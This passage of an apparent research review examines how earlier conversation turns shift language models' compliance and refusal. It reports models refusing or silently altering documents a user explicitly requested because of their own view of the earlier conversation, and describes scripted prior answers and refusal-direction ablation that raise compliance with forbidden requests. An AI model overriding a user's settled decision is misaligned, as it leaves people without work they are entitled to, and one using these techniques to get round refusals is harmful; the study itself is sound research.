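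If models followed these rules perfectly, an earlier exchange could make them more willing to swear or to name the worst restaurant, but not to do something that a root rule forbids. A previous answer isn't permission, whether the model wrote it or someone else scripted it.

So correct instruction following doesn't easily explain the most striking results in the compliance experiments. A scripted answer about one regulated substance doubled the compliance of GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, with requests about another. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. The instruction-following explanation could still be right if the model wrongly infers from the scripted answer that such answers are wanted and allowed here. But this is a weaker claim, because the model would no longer be following instructions well, and we need evidence that it made that inference.

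### When the instruction is explicit

A 2026 post on an internet forum reports an experiment that compared the effects of explicit instructions and earlier answers. Eight models got questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Zynthoria, an invented country. The right response is not to make up an answer. The experiment varied the instruction before the conversation, and in some conditions the conversation began with three real questions that the model answered correctly.

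| Condition (geography questions) | Correct refusals to invent an answer |
|---|---|
| No instruction about answering | 87.6% |
| Mild encouragement to try | 90.7% |
| Admitting ignorance forbidden | 64.7% |
| Refusing forbidden altogether | 53.7% |
| The same, after three answered factual questions | 54.3% |
| The same, after three answered geography questions | 72.2% |

Forbidding the models to admit ignorance lowered the rate by 26 percentage points. That is a shift of about 1.7 in log odds, roughly the size of the commitment effect Meincke and colleagues found, although the two experiments measured different behaviour. Three earlier answers to factual questions changed the rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

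The instruction-following account predicts this result, because the instruction already made clear that the model should answer and the earlier answers added no information. But the result is weaker evidence against priming than it looks. The models had answered easy questions correctly, as expected, and error-driven priming predicts almost no effect from an expected answer. A stronger test would be to have the model invent an answer first and then check whether it invents another.

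The post also overstates how firmly the data exclude an effect. Each condition had 637 replies. If we treat them as independent, the margin of error is about 5.5 points, so the true effect could be a few points in either direction. An average over eight models could also hide increases in some models and decreases in others, as happened in Jordan's experiments.

When the earlier questions were about real geography, correct refusals to describe an invented place rose by 18.5 points. But after three questions about real drugs, the models correctly declined to describe an invented drug only 42.2% of the time, compared with 70.5% without the earlier questions. The post suggests that the real places made the invented one stand out, whereas the drug questions led the models to adopt the persona of a helpful medical expert. Both explanations are reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test either,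 and it would have been just as easy to explain the opposite results.

The medical result may not be real in any case. The 70.5% baseline is an average over medical, legal and technical questions, so part of the difference may come from differences between the subjects. The experiment on these three subjects had only 360 replies across all models and conditions. Its scoring was also unreliable. A pattern-matching program and a language model both scored the replies, and their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.40 for geography and 0.08 for the other subjects.

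An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the experiment. Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the eight models tested, and it never invented an answer in the main comparison. According to the post, the findings hold when Sonnet 4.6 is excluded. The effect of the explicit instruction is large enough to take seriously, but someone else needs to replicate the effects of same-topic questions.

### When earlier turns outweigh the instruction

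Earlier turns can also make a model less willing to do something it would otherwise do readily. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, collected public reports of this. One user asked an assistant for another image prompt and called it the final attempt. The assistant listed the user's previous "final" attempts, described the requests as procrastination and declined. In another case, a programmer who wanted to learn had told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete class, the assistant refused because of the earlier rule, and the programmer was delighted.

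Both assistants refused because of something earlier in the conversation. One was following an instruction in the ordinary sense, because the programmer had asked it to refuse. The other drew its own conclusion about the user and acted on it without permission.

Yang studied this in a controlled experiment in which six models talked for ten rounds with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee, Alex, four months earlier. The executive remained sure of the decision in one version, had doubts in another, and came to regret it in a third. The executive then asked for a document that went against the conversation, which was an offer to bring Alex back in the first two versions and an announcement ruling out a return in the third. Each model went through each version 15 times.

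| Model | Documents written, out of 45 | Of these, with unrequested changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 29 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 |

The models wrote 197 of the 270 documents. When five of the six models received the same requests with no earlier conversation, they wrote all 130. Gemini was no longer available for this comparison, but it had withheld only one document. The earlier conversation clearly caused the refusals. The refusals also rule out a simple habit of going along with the user, because every model had taken part helpfully for ten rounds before the request.

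The implications for instruction following are less clear. Under OpenAI's ranking, a later instruction from the same user replaces an earlier one, so a model that followed this ranking should have written every document, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. But in a second scenario, where a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private, GPT-5.4 never wrote the email as requested. In 13 of 15 runs, its email only paused or delayed the public offering. Across all six models, only 9 of 90 emails carried out the founder's decision.

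A defender of the account could reply that the models were still trying to work out what the user really wanted, and some evidence supports this. Of the 49 responses that withheld the document about Alex without openly refusing, 44 cited the user's own earlier statements or commitments. Kimi also wrote the offer less often when the executive had wavered (4 of 15 times) than when the executive had been firm (8 of 15). A model trying to work out what the user wanted would respond to wavering, because it makes a change of mind look less settled.

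The models' opinions about Alex mattered too. Kimi and GLM mostly resisted writing the offer to bring Alex back but wrote the announcement in 29 of 30 runs, although both documents went against the earlier conversation. Yang also didn't separate the effect of the user's earlier statements from that of the model's replies, which had argued for a position. Repeating the final request with those replies deleted would show whether the models were holding the user to those statements or keeping to the position they had argued for.

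After the request, the executive asked each model whether there was anything else worth hearing. In 268 of 270 cases, the model gave an opinion based on the conversation. GPT-5.5 did so every time, even though it had already written every document. So nearly all the models had formed a similar kind of view from the history, but they differed in whether it interfered with their work. Earlier compliance may likewise leave an impression that changes one model's next answer but not another's.

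### Instructions spread over several turns

In 2025, Laban and colleagues found that models' performance fell by about 30% when they gave the details of a task over several messages instead of all at once. They called this getting "lost in conversation". Splitting up the details shouldn't matter much to a model that is good at interpreting conversations, but these models tended to settle on an early, wrong interpretation and had trouble recovering from it. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) reviews this and later research and suggests that models may rely too heavily on past turns that went wrong.

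The simulated users may be part of the reason the model appears to repeat itself against the user's wishes. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that they were passive and didn't correct the model's false assumptions. A real person who got the wrong thing would usually complain, so it is fair to take a user's silence as approval. On this view, the models misread how people express themselves. Rewriting the users' messages more clearly recovered much of the lost performance.

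*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports that spreading a task over several turns lowered average accuracy across eight models by 36.3 percentage points. Adding a neutral clarification, which changed neither the task nor the right answer, lowered it by another 4.4 points. When the conversation instead included a proposed change that the user then rejected, accuracy was 8.1 points lower than without that discussion.

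The rejected change should leave the task exactly as it was, yet it lowered performance more than the neutral clarification did. This resembles contextual entrainment. But the assistant's earlier behaviour was not the main cause, because putting the rejected change into a single message lowered performance almost as much (7.5 points). The models may also have misunderstood which version the user had settled on, so the result doesn't prove that priming was responsible.

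These weaknesses seem fixable. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) trained models to respond to a task spread over several messages as the same model would respond to the complete task in one message. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92–100% of their single-turn performance. Since each model was its own teacher, it must already have been able to do the tasks. In the experiments with proposed changes, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy on programming in every multi-turn condition, although models in general did worse with databases, actions and mathematics. A tendency to get stuck on earlier turns may therefore matter less in the newest assistants, at least for code.

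These findings all concern mistakes on permitted tasks. They are mixed on how well models interpret a conversation's history, so it would not be surprising if a model wrongly inferred what is allowed.

### Ordinary conversations that go wrong later

Most of the compliance experiments use unusual requests. In *Eudaimonia*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used real chats between people and ChatGPT to study everyday faults, such as flattering users, claiming to have feelings or failing to make clear that the assistant is an AI. For one part of the benchmark, they selected 229 conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply had no faults but a later one did. They gave 16 newer models the real conversation up to each user message and had another model judge the replies.

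All 15 models that also took the single-turn test did worse on this measure in the longer conversations. Grok 4.7, the best of them, had at least one fault in 39% of the conversations, compared with 32% of the single opening messages. GPT-6 Astra ranked second in both tests by the share of individual checks failed, failing 24.0% in the longer conversations and 19.2% on opening messages.

The increase can't be attributed to conversation length alone, because each check in the longer conversations covers several replies, which gives the model more chances to fail. The selection also required a later reply to go wrong, so it favoured conversations whose later messages were more likely to lead to a faulty reply. For example, someone may begin with small talk and then confide that nobody else understands them. A warm reply to that message could include a fault even if the message had opened the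 chat.

That would fit the instruction-following account, as does the finding from the persona research that the latest user message largely predicts how close a reply is to the usual Assistant. But the models' context also included ChatGPT's earlier replies, and the models could have picked up their tone. One could test which explanation is right by giving a model the later message alone, then adding the user's earlier messages, and then adding ChatGPT's replies.

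### Refusal and the model's judgement of harm

If an earlier answer changes how a model interprets a request, the change should be visible in its activations. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues identified a single direction in activation space that seemed to control refusal. Removing it suppressed refusals of many kinds of harmful request, and they concluded that it was necessary and sufficient for refusing. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the experiment and also found far fewer refusals of harmful requests.

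A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), complicates this. It built 11 refusal directions for Gemma 2 9B from different kinds of refused request. Strengthening any of them increased refusals along a similar curve, but the choice of direction could also affect the reason the model gave. For example, after one change to the prompts used to build a direction, the model declined by saying that an AI has no personal experiences. These effects were partial, and some changes to the prompts did not change the reason. Still, the results give some support, from inside the model, to the idea that refusals differ by reason, which Jordan's proposal about the scope of a refusal depends on.

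Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. At the last token of the user's request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model refused. At the token that closes the user's turn, activations grouped by whether the model refused, regardless of harm. Zhao and colleagues confirmed the difference by steering the two separately. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it, or represent it as harmless and still refuse.

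An earlier answer could thus lead to compliance in at least two ways. It could make the new request look harmless, as a user's explanation of an innocent purpose might. Or it could make the model less likely to refuse without changing how harmful the model judges the request to be. Only the first is clearly a change of interpretation. The second could happen because the model infers that the answer is permitted, but narrow priming and persona drift would also produce it.

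*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) found that, in three small models, the signal of harm grew clearer as harmful conversations went on but was only weakly related to a rough measure of refusal. If larger models behave the same way, their compliance late in such conversations isn't due to a failure to detect the harm. That would count against the version of the instruction-following account in which the history simply makes the request look acceptable.

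A harmless exchange before a harmful request seems to change the refusal signal little. A detector of this signal, described in *ALTSTEER* (2026), responded to 93.0% of harmful requests presented alone and 89.5% of those that followed a harmless question and answer on the same topic. Longer interactions have no consistent effect on refusal either. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eight models' refusal rates in one turn and over many turns. The rates differed by about six percentage points on average, with four models refusing more in the longer tasks and four refusing less. This comparison is rough because the two tests also differed in format.

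*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) offers more direct evidence that a conversation's history affects the model in ways its meaning doesn't explain. It compared conversations in which the user reached the same final position by different routes. In 12 of 13 selected cases, reversing a difference between them inside the model restored a refusal. An ideal interpreter should usually respond the same way if the user's final position is the same. Because the cases were selected, the result can't show how common the effect is, and a user who has hesitated may reasonably seem different from one who hasn't. But the conversation had left a trace in the model that restating the position did not remove, and that trace affected refusal.

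### What would count against the account?

The main objection to the instruction-following account is that it can explain both compliance and refusal. If a model complies after an earlier answer, we can say that the answer implied permission, and if it refuses, that the answer implied a wish to keep to safe topics. Jordan's harmless questions lowered compliance, the scripted answers in Meincke and colleagues' experiment raised it, and the geography and drug questions had opposite effects on invented answers. We could propose an implied instruction to explain each of these results.

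To establish what a conversation implies independently of what the model does, an experimenter could show each history and final request to raters who don't know how the model responded, and ask them what the user wants and whether the developer would allow it. If two histories get the same ratings but different compliance rates, the difference probably isn't due to how the model interprets the conversation. The raters would have to be people or a different model, because the tested model might explain its behaviour with reasons that didn't affect it.

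The formula at the start also leads to another test. Suppose a model names the worst hotel 30% of the time after a scripted answer about restaurants and 20% of the time after a scripted refusal, a gap of 0.54 in log odds. The experimenter adds a developer instruction that frank opinions about any business are welcome, whatever the assistant said before. If compliance rises to about 80% after both histories, the earlier answer mattered only because it suggested that such opinions were allowed. If it rises to 86% and 78%, the gap is still about 0.55 and that explanation fails. The forum experiment comes close to this design, but its earlier answers were harmless and it had no matching history of refusals.

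The account would also be less plausible if paraphrasing an earlier answer without changing its meaning changed later compliance. The same is true if an answer kept its effect after the user had withdrawn the question and the developer had called the answer a mistake. The rejected changes that lowered accuracy and Ren and Wang's test with swapped labels both suggest that something like this can happen.

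Deleting the assistant's replies doesn't always show which explanation is right. If the effect survives, the replies weren't necessary for it, which is strong evidence against priming by the model's own answers. If the effect disappears, that counts against the instruction-following account only if the replies contained nothing that the final request needed. In the restaurant example, deleting the comparison would also delete the scores the model needs to identify the worst restaurant.
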